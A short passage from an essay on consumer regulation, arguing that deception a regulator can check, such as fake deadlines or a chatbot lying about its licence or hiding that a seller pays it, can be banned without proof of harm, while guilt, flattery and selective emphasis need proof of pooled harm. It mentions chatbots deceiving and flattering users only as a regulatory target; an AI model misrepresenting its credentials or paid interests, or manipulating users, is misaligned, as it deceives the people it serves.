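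Whether the law should require proof of harm probably depends on the method of persuasion. Regulators can check whether a deadline is real, whether a chatbot has the licence it claims and whether a seller is paying it, so the law can reasonably ban deception about these things without proof of harm. EU consumer law has treated false deadlines this way for about two decades without outlawing ordinary advertising. Guilt, flattery and selective emphasis are harder to define, so it seems sensible to require proof of some harm in those cases. The harm to each person need not be severe, as long as regulators can add up the losses of everyone who heard the same kind of pitch.
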